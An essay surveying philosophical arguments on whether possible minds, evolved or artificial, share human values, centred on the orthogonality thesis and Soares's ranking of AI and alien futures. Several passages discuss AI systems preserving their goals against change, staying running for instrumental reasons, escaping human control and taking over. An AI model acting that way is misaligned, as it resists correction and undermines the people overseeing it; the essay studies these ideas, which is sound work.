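# Do all possible minds share human values, or only evolved ones?

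## The space of possible minds and the question asked of it

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, including minds that evolved, minds that engineers build and minds that will never exist. Philosophers and AI researchers use the phrase to discuss minds in general without assuming that human minds are typical. One question they ask is which human values other minds would share. Humans avoid injury, look after their children, resent cheats and sometimes inconvenience themselves to help strangers. Some of these concerns may come with having a mind at all, others with being conscious or having evolved, and a few may be peculiar to humans.

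The answer affects what we should expect intelligent aliens to want, if any exist. It also matters for AI, because engineers now build systems that reason and plan but did not evolve. People who disagree about the answer are often thinking of different minds, different values, or even different questions, so these need to be distinguished first.

### Where the idea comes from

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted researchers to compare many kinds of system, natural and artificial, and work out how they differ, rather than try again to draw a single line between minds and everything else. *The Universe of Minds*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), describes two parts of this plan: a survey of what different minds can do, and a study of which virtual machines (roughly, ways of organising software, whatever hardware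 runs it) could explain those abilities. Sloman expected the space to have many breaks, rather than form a smooth scale or divide into two groups. For example, only some systems can model other minds, and only some of those with motives also have motives about their motives, as a smoker does who wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

Decades later, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman added that the range of possible artificial designs is even larger than the range of biological ones, because fewer constraints apply to it. In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues draw maps that place cells, brains, robots and human–AI pairs along a few dimensions, and they find tight clusters with large empty regions between them. On their map of systems without neurons, they interpret most of the empty space as designs that neither evolution nor engineers have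 tried yet, rather than designs that cannot work. They warn that positions on this map are only relative and that it has no unit of distance, so nobody can measure how big an empty region is.

A much simpler map shaped the argument over AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described it in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to picture a tiny circle containing all humans, inside a slightly larger circle containing all biological life, with minds-in-general filling the rest of a huge map. The map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, meaning processes that search out some results over others. Yudkowsky put natural selection in that larger space but outside the space of minds, because it builds complicated machinery without thinking.

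He drew the regions a little differently in a June 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. The human dot sits inside a region of transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than humans but are still recognisably people. That region sits inside a larger one of posthuman minds, which are whatever transhumans might grow into, and all other possible minds lie outside it.

The essay also contains a counting argument about the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A trillion bits have 2 to the power of a trillion possible settings, so a claim that all minds do X has roughly that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that one should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

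Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds is hard to fault as a warning against overconfidence, but it is weaker as a refutation. A huge number of cases threatens a generalisation only if the cases can vary in the relevant way. For example, no mind that can be specified in a trillion bits starts out with two trillion bits of independent knowledge, and considering more such minds would not change that, because a trillion bits cannot hold that much. Philosophers who think that consciousness or reason brings certain values with it believe that minds are constrained in their values too, and the number of possible minds does not show that they are wrong.

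Yampolskiy tried to define the space of possible minds precisely by treating minds as programs. He assumes materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, and infers that software could in principle simulate any human or animal mind accurately. Every mind then corresponds to some program, given a machine to run it on. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind corresponds to a different whole number. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he takes one whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the favourite number to N+1. If one differing fact is enough to make a different mind, he can repeat this forever. The set of minds is therefore infinite but countable, which means one could in principle list them so that each appears at some finite position.

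The proof is sound on its own terms, but it shows very little about values, because its infinitely many minds differ only in their favourite number. If M is kind to children, so are all the others. A space of minds can be infinite even if they all share the same values, so the case for variety in values needs a different basis.

### Which minds

The question involves four sets of minds, each contained in the next. Human minds are the smallest set. Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion humans have ever lived, and their minds are remarkably alike. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) compares two people who seem vastly different, the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill. He argues that they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, with the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and brain chemistry.

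Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason for the likeness. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently. Then only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, which is too few for selection to favour the adaptation much. A complex adaptation therefore spreads through a sexually reproducing species only when nearly everyone already has the parts it depends on.

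The next set contains every evolved mind on Earth, including those of crows, octopuses and perhaps bees. A wider set contains evolved minds anywhere. An evolved mind here is one whose basic design natural selection produced. A faithful software copy of a human brain would still count, because copying changes the material but not the design. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, reads Sloman's phrase as covering extraterrestrial intelligence and forms of evolved intelligence that are possible but have never occurred. The largest set, all possible minds, also includes every artificial mind that anyone could build.

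We have observed evolved minds on only one planet, which is weak evidence about evolved minds elsewhere. Imagination doesn't help much, because almost everything people have imagined about aliens transfers earthly life forms and human psychology to them, as the astronomer S. G. Djorgovski (2026) observes in *Imagining the Alien*. Aliens may still have motives like ours, but that claim needs an argument from how selection works.

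Conscious minds, meaning those with subjective experience, cut across these nested sets. Some evolved minds, perhaps those of the simplest animals, may lack such experience, and some artificial minds may have it. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median estimate was a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. If those experts are right, the set of conscious minds includes some evolved minds and some artificial ones, so a claim about conscious minds is different from a claim about evolved minds. The boundary of the set may also be unclear. Sloman thinks the ordinary notion of consciousness is too confused to pick out a single thing, and Shanahan suspects that aspects of consciousness could occur separately in a machine.

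### What it means to share a value

A value here is something a mind cares about in a way that steers its choices. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Most people want money as an instrumental goal and their children's well-being as a final goal.

Two agents can want the same thing in these two ways. Bostrom's example is survival. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent might place none on it and still try to keep itself running, because it can do more for its goal while it is running. The two would look alike until the artificial agent finished its task or found a successor that could do it better. It would then have no reason to survive, while the human still would. A mind shares human values in the strict sense only if it wants what humans want as an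 end in itself.

Human values are also a mixed lot, and it helps to keep three layers apart.

The first layer consists of the basic drives to avoid injury, get food and energy, reproduce, and protect offspring. Bostrom thinks it would not be hugely surprising to find such motives in a random intelligent alien, because the alien would also have evolved.

The second layer consists of social motives, including loyalty, reciprocity, resentment of free-riders and concern for reputation. For example, a tenant who is furious with a flatmate for never washing up may still be furious on the day she moves out, when she has nothing left to gain from it. Bostrom is more guarded about this layer, saying only that a member of an intelligent *social* species might have such motives. He qualifies the last motive on his list, concern with reputation, with "perhaps even".

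The third layer, impartial concern, means caring about the welfare of strangers and other kinds of being for its own sake. People show it when they pay anonymously for eye surgery in a country they will never visit, or give up eggs for the hens' sake.

The layers leave out a lot, including curiosity, music and humor, but they show why "human values" is too broad a category. A tiger has the basic drives but, as a solitary animal, few of the social motives. Impartial concern is uneven even among humans. A theory could therefore be right that every evolved mind fears injury but wrong that they all care about strangers.

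### Possible minds, common minds and likely minds

People who argue about alien or artificial values tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a mind without human values is possible. The second is how common such minds are within some class, such as evolved minds or all minds. The third is how likely a given process, such as natural selection or a particular way of training an AI, is to produce such a mind.

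Suppose a bag can hold marbles of any of a thousand colours, and a single factory fills it, making nine red marbles for every orange one. The bag could hold a green marble, and red is only one of the thousand possible colours. But the chance that the next marble drawn is red is nine in ten. Someone who reasoned only from the number of colours the bag can hold would wrongly put that chance at one in a thousand.

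One can also make the opposite mistake. If the factory had stocked only green dye, it would never produce a red marble, even though red marbles fit easily in the bag. So the example doesn't support the hope that AI systems will turn out like people. It shows that one has to examine the process that produces a mind, as one would examine the factory to learn which marbles it makes.

Yudkowsky points out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program performs multiplication, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Bostrom also distinguishes what is possible from what is easy to build. His orthogonality thesis claims that almost any final goal could go with almost any degree of intelligence. In a footnote, he says that this concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving an AI a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

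How common a kind of mind is depends on the class of minds being considered. Evolved minds are produced by natural selection, so asking what share of them have social motives is close to asking how often natural selection produces social motives. No such process generates the class of all possible minds, so claims about what "most possible minds" want have no definite meaning until someone decides how to weight them.

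AI minds come from training, which differs from natural selection in specific ways. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts the two in *The space of minds* (2025). Animal intelligence evolved through competition for survival in a dangerous physical world full of rivals and allies. Language models learn first to imitate human text, then to collect rewards on set tasks, and then, to some degree, to win users' approval. Karpathy calls them humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence, but adds that they remain rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from human writing.

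People now often call AI "alien", a word that blurs the same distinctions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates several of its meanings. The AI researcher Jakub Pachocki, for instance, has called advanced AI an "alien mind" because the process that produces it is so unlike biological cognition. Other writers suggest that an AI's goals may be alien. An unfamiliar process might produce unfamiliar goals, but that prediction needs evidence.

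Six positions compete to answer the question about values, and they do not all address the same version of it:

- Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could have almost any final goal, human or otherwise.
- Natural selection tends to give evolved minds some of the same drives and social motives wherever they arise, while artificial minds need have none of them.
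- Consciousness brings some values with it, because a mind that can feel pleasure and pain already has something that matters to it.
- Reason leads sufficiently capable minds to the same values, because some moral claims are true or binding on any reasoner and a good enough reasoner will find them and act on them.
- Agents of every origin face some of the same pressures, such as limited resources and the presence of other agents, and these pressures push them towards common aims.
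- What an AI values depends on how its developers train it and on what data, so the size of the space of possible minds says little about the minds that people will actually build.

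## The view that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself that it should treat others well, but if the thesis is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee this. Orthogonal means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. One highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another might want to make as many paperclips as possible, which has become the standard example.

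A paperclip maximiser would have none of the three layers of human values as final goals, though it might avoid damage, keep its promises and even help strangers when this led to more paperclips. But the thesis also implies that a superintelligent machine could have all three layers.

### What the thesis covers

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A person who plans a perfect burglary is intelligent in this sense, even if the burglary is wrong. Bostrom chose this narrow meaning because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can plan very well without meeting some philosophers' standards for full rationality. He therefore doesn't have to deny that there are moral facts, or that a fully rational agent would act on them. His argument requires only that a superb planner could lack whatever else it takes to grasp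 those facts.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a very complex goal, because it lacks the memory to store the goal and the processing power to connect it to its decisions. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, is blunter about the exceptions. He writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. These exclusions barely weaken the thesis, since none of them depends on whether a goal is kind or cruel.

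### If beliefs could motivate by themselves

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If you learn that the bath is overflowing, you go upstairs only because you don't want a wet ceiling. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything there is to know, including what people call good, without wanting anything new.

Bostrom welcomes the support of Hume's theory but says his thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and believing that suffering is bad gives anyone some motive to prevent it, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override that motive. Or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. Or its makeup might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, even though it reliably pursues a goal.

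Bostrom's reply about overriding desires concedes more than he admits. An AI that always put making paperclips ahead of preventing suffering would still want to prevent suffering, and would act on that desire whenever doing so didn't mean making fewer paperclips. Intelligence would then bring a weak form of impartial concern. The other two replies avoid this problem, but they require a mind that either misses certain truths or doesn't hold beliefs as we do. Anyone who thinks reason leads highly capable minds to the same values has to address whether such a mind could miss moral truths, if there are any.

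### From agents in theory to agents people could build

Bostrom argued for his thesis only briefly. Armstrong's argument is longer, starting with agents that could exist only in theory and moving on to superintelligences that humans might build. In an online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he says he is writing mainly for philosophers who assume that a smart enough AI would find the right morality. He will consider the paper a success if they have to argue for this assumption.

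He begins with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical recipe for an ideal agent. The agent receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating them, discards those that contradict what it has observed, and gives simpler programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then uses those weights to calculate the average reward the remaining programs predict for each plan, and acts on the plan with the highest average. The method is the same whatever the reward is for, so engineers could tie the reward to the number of paperclips made or the number of people fed.

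AIXI would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. It is also less flexible than this description suggests. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital by Yudkowsky and his co-editors, notes that agents of this type can have goals only about their own inputs, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give one the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter could meet its goal equally well by jamming the counter at a high number or by making paperclips.

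Armstrong extends the argument from ideal agents to physical ones by imagining an AIXI-like being with some goal G that must design an agent to pursue G as well as possible in our universe. If it could succeed, then an efficient physical agent with goal G is possible, even though the designer itself could not exist. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must claim that the designer would fail, that a human society with vast resources and a million years would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one.

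Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims, but he acknowledges that they all follow from one claim, that no efficient physical agent with goal G can exist. If that claim were true, we would expect every designer to fail. The list therefore illustrates what a sceptic is committed to but adds no independent evidence. Still, it is hard to see what would make such an agent impossible if G is making paperclips.

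Armstrong argues that if people could build human-level AI at all, they could build one with any goal that a human has ever had. He points to the variety of human motives, which have included those of saints, serial killers and the crowds that enjoyed public executions. A digital copy of a person's brain, for example, would be an AI with that person's goals. Some AI designs keep the goal in a separate component that engineers could replace, but Armstrong doesn't rely on these, because neural networks and humans are not organised that way.

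Armstrong then widens the range of goals. Humans pursue far more varied things as means than as ends. They fill in forms, assemble cars and put sharks into tanks because someone pays them, and with a gun to their heads they would do almost anything. He proposes building the gunman and the victim into one AI. A simple subroutine checks progress towards G and threatens to erase the rest of the system, a human-level intelligence strongly motivated to survive. The combined machine would work hard at G, whatever G is.

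Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that test the machine has G as a final goal. But the part that does the thinking wants to survive and pursues G only as a means to that. If the gunman were disconnected, the work would stop. Although the distinction may not matter to people the machine harms, the example shows more about what machines can be made to do than about what minds can value.

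The last step addresses opponents who might accept everything so far but hold that goals converge as minds improve, so that every superintelligence ends up with one of a few goals. Armstrong answers that this would have to happen even when designers foresaw it and tried to prevent it. For example, a criminal gang building a superintelligence to rob banks would use every method it had to stop the machine from developing a conscience, and convergence implies that all such gangs must fail.

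He adds an argument about oracles, meaning superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If a human-level AI with goal G had access to an oracle, it could use the oracle to predict the result of each available action, then choose the action that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible would have to say that nobody can build an oracle, or that an oracle loses its skill at prediction when someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

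The oracle argument is the best part of the paper because it resembles how governments already use experts. Ministers of ordinary intelligence use expert advice to pursue all sorts of policies, and the advice is just as accurate when the policy is bad. An oracle that refused to help would have a goal of its own besides answering accurately, and an opponent would need to explain why every possible oracle must have that goal.

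Armstrong admits that his case is weaker against a more modest opponent, who says only that some large classes of goals are impossible for any superintelligence we could build. For agents that humans could build, he says he has made the thesis more likely but has not proved it. He claims that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of such agents.

### Whether any argument could convince every mind

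In Read the Sequences' *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky applies his trillion-bit counting argument to persuasion. He infers that however convincing a moral argument seems to us, at least one possible mind would not accept it.

He supports this by describing persuasion as a physical process. Suppose a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. Someone could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under that transistor. Just as the transistor is about to output +3 volts, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. This happens however good the argument is, because whether a mind accepts an argument depends on how that mind is built.

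But the same gray man could stop a machine from accepting that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky's example shows that some possible minds would reject a true moral argument, just as some would reject a sound proof, but this gives no reason to doubt the argument or the proof. The Arbital entry concedes much of this. A sceptic can agree that the space of possible minds includes paperclip maximisers and add that they must be weak, defective or unlikely to arise, as one would expect of minds that get simple sums wrong. The size of the space alone supports at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. Another Arbital entry, *Mind design space is wide*, also allows that most minds might share some property even if not all do.

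The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect, because a machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount its stock and build bridges that fell down, but a machine could want paperclips without being wrong about anything. Yudkowsky's better argument builds on this difference.

### The weak form and the strong form

The Arbital entry distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips for their own sake, since an agent can work out how to make them. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be especially complicated, inefficient or twisted, and that it faces no difficulties beyond those of making paperclips.

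The entry's test is to suppose that aliens credibly promised us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble planning how to make a lot of them. We would fund research that might help later, and we wouldn't forget to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans without the payment. Some goals fail this test for reasons unrelated to values. For example, no payment would help us make the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

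The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because it couldn't see how pointless they are, and if that blind spot made it worse at thinking in general. Yudkowsky thinks it needs no such blind spot. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that understood exactly what a benevolence pill did would still refuse it, because it would make fewer paperclips once it was benevolent.

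As a reader objected beneath the entry, this shows only that an agent would try to keep its goal, not that it could succeed while becoming much more intelligent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related doubt in the same discussion. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if the thesis required a paperclip maximiser to be only half as efficient as its rivals, though he would call that version very likely.

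Christiano had doubts about the thesis because maintaining a particular goal might take extra resources. A large mind might have to work constantly to stop some of its internal processes from gaining influence in ways that undermine the goal. Useful learning methods might work best on quantities that the agent senses directly, so caring about anything in the outside world would take extra effort. Taking a complicated goal into account throughout a very large system might also require a lot of resources. Human values are complicated and mostly about the outside world, and Christiano thought the thesis much more likely to fail for them than for the goal of making paperclips.

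Such losses might be small. In a rough model of two projects racing to take over the world, Christiano estimated that a 5% disadvantage in productivity would cut a project's chance of being ahead from 50% to about 48%. He called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic.

A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, raises another possible difficulty. It accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible but doubts that a mind could keep such a goal without much extra effort as its understanding of the world changed. "Paperclip" is a human-scale category, so a mind that described the world in terms of fundamental physics would have to keep translating between the two. That is fair, but "child", "promise" and "suffering" are also human-scale categories, and they are much harder to define than "paperclip". If translation is a serious burden, it is a greater one for a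 mind with human values than for a paperclip maximiser.

The weak form is therefore well supported. The strong form is plausible for simple goals, although nobody has shown that the difficulties it involves are negligible. Doubts about the strong form are not evidence that capable minds will share our values.

### Whether a capable mind would rethink its goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize how people use the orthogonality thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI might destroy humanity as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

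The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept it on that reading. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence of the kind humans have to escape human control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. A chess program has no information about anything beyond its board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that there is a world outside the game, with an electricity supply and people who might switch it off. A program that could realise this, they suggest, could also ask whether winning at chess is worth doing.

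Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program far beyond today's. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill everyone. Yet they seem to suppose that it could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that greatly exceeded us in every kind of thinking should be able to as well.

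The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could certainly have those thoughts, but that considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", it will consider the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal, and correctly reject it.

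The machine could reflect on its goal too, but it would need some standard for judging the alternatives. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Until it changed its mind, it would still judge by the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches, and promises a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then adopt the new goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

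Häggström also admits that his case assumes a mind can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute. The assumption would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be compelled to act on. He is sceptical that such truths exist, but doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

His reply is convincing for a mind with one clear goal. Müller and Cannon's evidence comes from humans, who have many conflicting goals. A lawyer who gives up her career to look after her father has judged one thing she cares about by another. Her example doesn't show that a mind with a single goal would find a reason to abandon it, but it does suggest that a mind with a jumble of half-formed goals, like ours, might change a good deal as it thought things over. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger if AI turns out to be like that.

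Their objection doesn't affect the weak form, which they accept for intelligence as Bostrom defines it. It would count against the strong form if the broad understanding that makes an AI powerful also tended to make it abandon strange goals. They have shown that such an AI could question its goals, which Häggström grants, but they haven't shown that it would be dissatisfied with the answers.

### Whether an intelligence needs values to see what is relevant

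The systems theorist Heylighen (2026) raises a different objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks a mind without many built-in values could not be intelligent in the real world, because it would have no way to tell what is relevant.

His argument rests on the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a system can ignore the countless facts and possibilities that don't matter to its task. He estimates that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could check them all to find the best, and life outside a game or a page of text is even more open-ended.

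Animals cope with the explosion of possibilities because evolution gave them many partial evaluations that direct their attention. Pain and bitter tastes signal harm, and animals see dangers and opportunities but overlook most of the background. Heylighen argues that large language models cope because they learn from human writing, which combines knowledge with values. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, such a model would never propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. A machine forced to judge every step by a single goal would lose the partial evaluations that narrow its options and face the full explosion of possibilities again.

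Heylighen is right that no physical agent can examine every option, and this counts against picturing a future AI as a perfect maximiser. But Bostrom requires only that an agent be good at planning, and Armstrong had already granted that AIXI is impossible in practice. Chess programs show that an agent can plan well without exhaustive search. They beat every human by learning which positions tend to lead to a win. To do this they need some way to tell what is relevant to winning, but they don't need fear, loyalty or concern for strangers.

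Heylighen would answer that shortcuts for chess don't carry over to the open world, where an agent needs much broader experience of what matters. Even if so, an agent can use that experience without sharing the values behind it. A con artist understands well what matters to a lonely widower, and uses that understanding to steal his money. Similarly, an AI could learn from human writing what people notice, fear and want, and use that knowledge for some other goal.

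Heylighen's own account of language models also supports this view. He says they take their goals from their users, some of whom are criminals, and that developers must train them to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, though such training offers no guarantee. If a model's knowledge were inseparable from decent values, this training would hardly be necessary.

So the frame problem isn't an objection to the weak form. It gives some support to doubts about the strong form, because a system that learns what is relevant from human text may acquire some goals more easily than others. It therefore mainly concerns which goals are likely, given a particular way of building AI.

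### What the thesis leaves open about actual AI

Critics complain that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as though it showed what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this switch exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair against anyone who moves straight from "an AI could want only paperclips" to "an AI probably will want something like that", because neither form of the thesis assigns a probability to any goal.

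Armstrong himself wrote that a particular team will build the first advanced AIs with particular methods, and will probably aim at a small part of the space of goals. He thought the thesis mattered to these developers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone would not guarantee good goals, so they would have to build those goals in deliberately. Yudkowsky and his co-editors similarly conclude that people can build a benevolent AI, but that if they get it wrong, the AI will not become benevolent on its own.

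Bostrom still thought that AI goals and behaviour could be predictable. If designers can reliably give an AI the goal they intend, one can predict its behaviour from that goal. If engineers copy a human brain in software, the copy may inherit human motives, though these could become corrupted along the way. And if the same means serve many different goals, which he calls instrumental convergence, one can predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two cases, because its developers do not write its goals into it directly and it is not a copy of anyone's brain, although it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

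## The view that evolved minds resemble us more than artificial ones will

The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI with human values and for one with none of them. Many people who accept it expect intelligent aliens to share some of our values, even if their bodies are very different from ours, because natural selection produced both them and us. They expect AI to share fewer, even though humans build it, because it has a different origin.

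### What our sample of minds can show

Until recently, every mind anyone had observed had evolved. People, dogs and crows all want to avoid injury and look after their young. We can't tell from evolved minds alone whether these wants come from having a mind, in which case all minds would share them, or from having evolved.

Suppose an urn holds iron balls and wooden balls. You draw fifty with a magnet, so all of them are iron, and all of them turn out to be red. You can be confident that the next iron ball will be red too, but it is less clear what color the wooden ones are.

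Suppose you started with three explanations of the colours that you thought equally likely. Someone may have painted every ball red. They may have painted the iron balls red and given each wooden ball one of ten colours at random, including red. Or they may have given every ball one of the ten colours at random. Before you drew anything, the chance that a particular wooden ball was red was 40%, the average of 100%, 10% and 10%. The fifty red balls practically rule out the third explanation but fit the other two equally well. The chance that a wooden ball is red rises to 55%, and it stays there even if you draw another million iron balls.

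Because all animals evolved, observing them gives only a little evidence about minds that didn't evolve, and studying more animals soon stops adding to it. To learn more, we would have to examine a mind that didn't evolve or find out why evolved minds resemble ours. If the resemblance turned out to have a cause found only in evolved minds, for instance, we would expect other minds to lack it.

People who hold this view think many human values come from evolution rather than from having a mind. For example, we fear injury because animals that didn't fear it tended to die before they could breed. That explanation depends on natural selection, so it gives no reason to expect the same fear in a mind that came about in another way. Language models, if they count as minds, may be the first we have encountered that didn't evolve. In that case, finding out what they value would teach us more about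 which values all minds share than studying many more species would.

Knowing why a value evolved also helps us predict the values of other evolved minds. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Natural selection gives us reason to think that the monster would want to mate, but with another monster. Similarly, an alien might love its own young without caring about ours. It would share with us the general value of loving one's own young, but that might not benefit us at all.

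### The argument step by step

Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in 2012, writing that an AI can be "far less human-like in its motivations than a space alien". The alien would probably have the basic drives, since it evolved, but an AI "need not care intrinsically about any of those things", even slightly. He added that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi for ever, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

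Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection tends to give the minds it produces certain motives, such as fear of injury and care for offspring.
2. Some human values are those motives, or grew out of them.
3. A random evolved mind will therefore probably share more of our values than a random possible mind.
4. AI systems come from a different process.
5. An AI will therefore probably share fewer of our values than a random alien would.

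The first two premises are easy to accept for the basic drives, since an animal indifferent to predators would leave few descendants on any planet. They are less certain for social motives, which a solitary species might lack. They are least certain for impartial concern, because giving money to strangers who will never repay you does not obviously help you leave more descendants. The argument therefore best supports the prediction that aliens will share our basic drives, which tigers also have.

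The argument can avoid the vague idea of a random possible mind by comparing aliens directly with the AI systems that people are likely to build. But it then needs an extra premise, that nothing in an AI's development shapes it as natural selection shaped us. Someone who grew up in Lisbon is far more likely to speak Portuguese than a random person is, but that doesn't show they are more likely to speak it than a particular person from Oslo, who may have taken lessons for ten years.

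### How Soares ranks possible futures

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, makes the comparison in much more detail. Soares asks how well the future would go in four scenarios, which he ranks from best to worst:

- People build superintelligent AI and manage to aim it at what they would ideally want.
- People somehow carry on for ever without building advanced AI.
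- A random alien species, which has already solved this problem with its own AI, turns up tomorrow and takes over.
- People build a superintelligence that is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not what they would ideally want.

He intuitively expects the value of the future to fall by a large factor at each step down the list. He is firm that misaligned AI would do drastically worse than random aliens. He thinks it is plausible, but much harder to predict, that aliens would do drastically worse than unaided humans.

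Soares sorts outcomes into seven classes, from a strong utopia, which realises at least 95% of the future's potential value, to a strong dystopia, which is about as bad as physically possible. If humans never build superintelligence, he thinks there is a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overrun us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that we keep control of our part of the universe. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with their own AI.

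He uses these chances to derive odds for the whole scenario of 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1, from strong utopia down to weak dystopia, with almost no chance of strong dystopia. The two kinds of utopia together have a probability of about 18%. The most likely outcome, at about 42%, is a future that is no worse than an empty universe but contains little or no conscious experience.

Soares warns that he came up with these figures off the cuff, without a quantitative model, and might change them after a few more minutes of thought. He gives them because he thinks even unstable numbers are more informative than words like "unlikely". That is a good reason to publish them, but they can't support his ranking because they come from the same intuitions as the ranking. The odds also combine evolved aliens with alien-built AI, so they don't show how much better he thinks one is than the other.

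His comparison is also uneven because the aliens on his list are a random species among those that survived their own AI, while the AI on his list has gone wrong by definition. Misaligned AI can still be bad to very different degrees, so the ranking is informative, but only about how badly things go once people fail to get the AI they wanted. The argument from evolution is meant to show what to expect of AI in general. Soares thinks the difference hardly matters, because he expects today's methods to produce misaligned AI by default. Someone who doubts that has no reason to accept that aliens would do better than AI in general.

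### Why Soares expects more from evolution than from training

Soares prefers the aliens mainly because he thinks similar processes must produce minds with similar values. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, yet few people want more copies of their genes. They want food, sex, company and happy children, and pursuing these tended to lead to descendants where our ancestors lived. Soares describes such wants as pieces into which the original target shattered.

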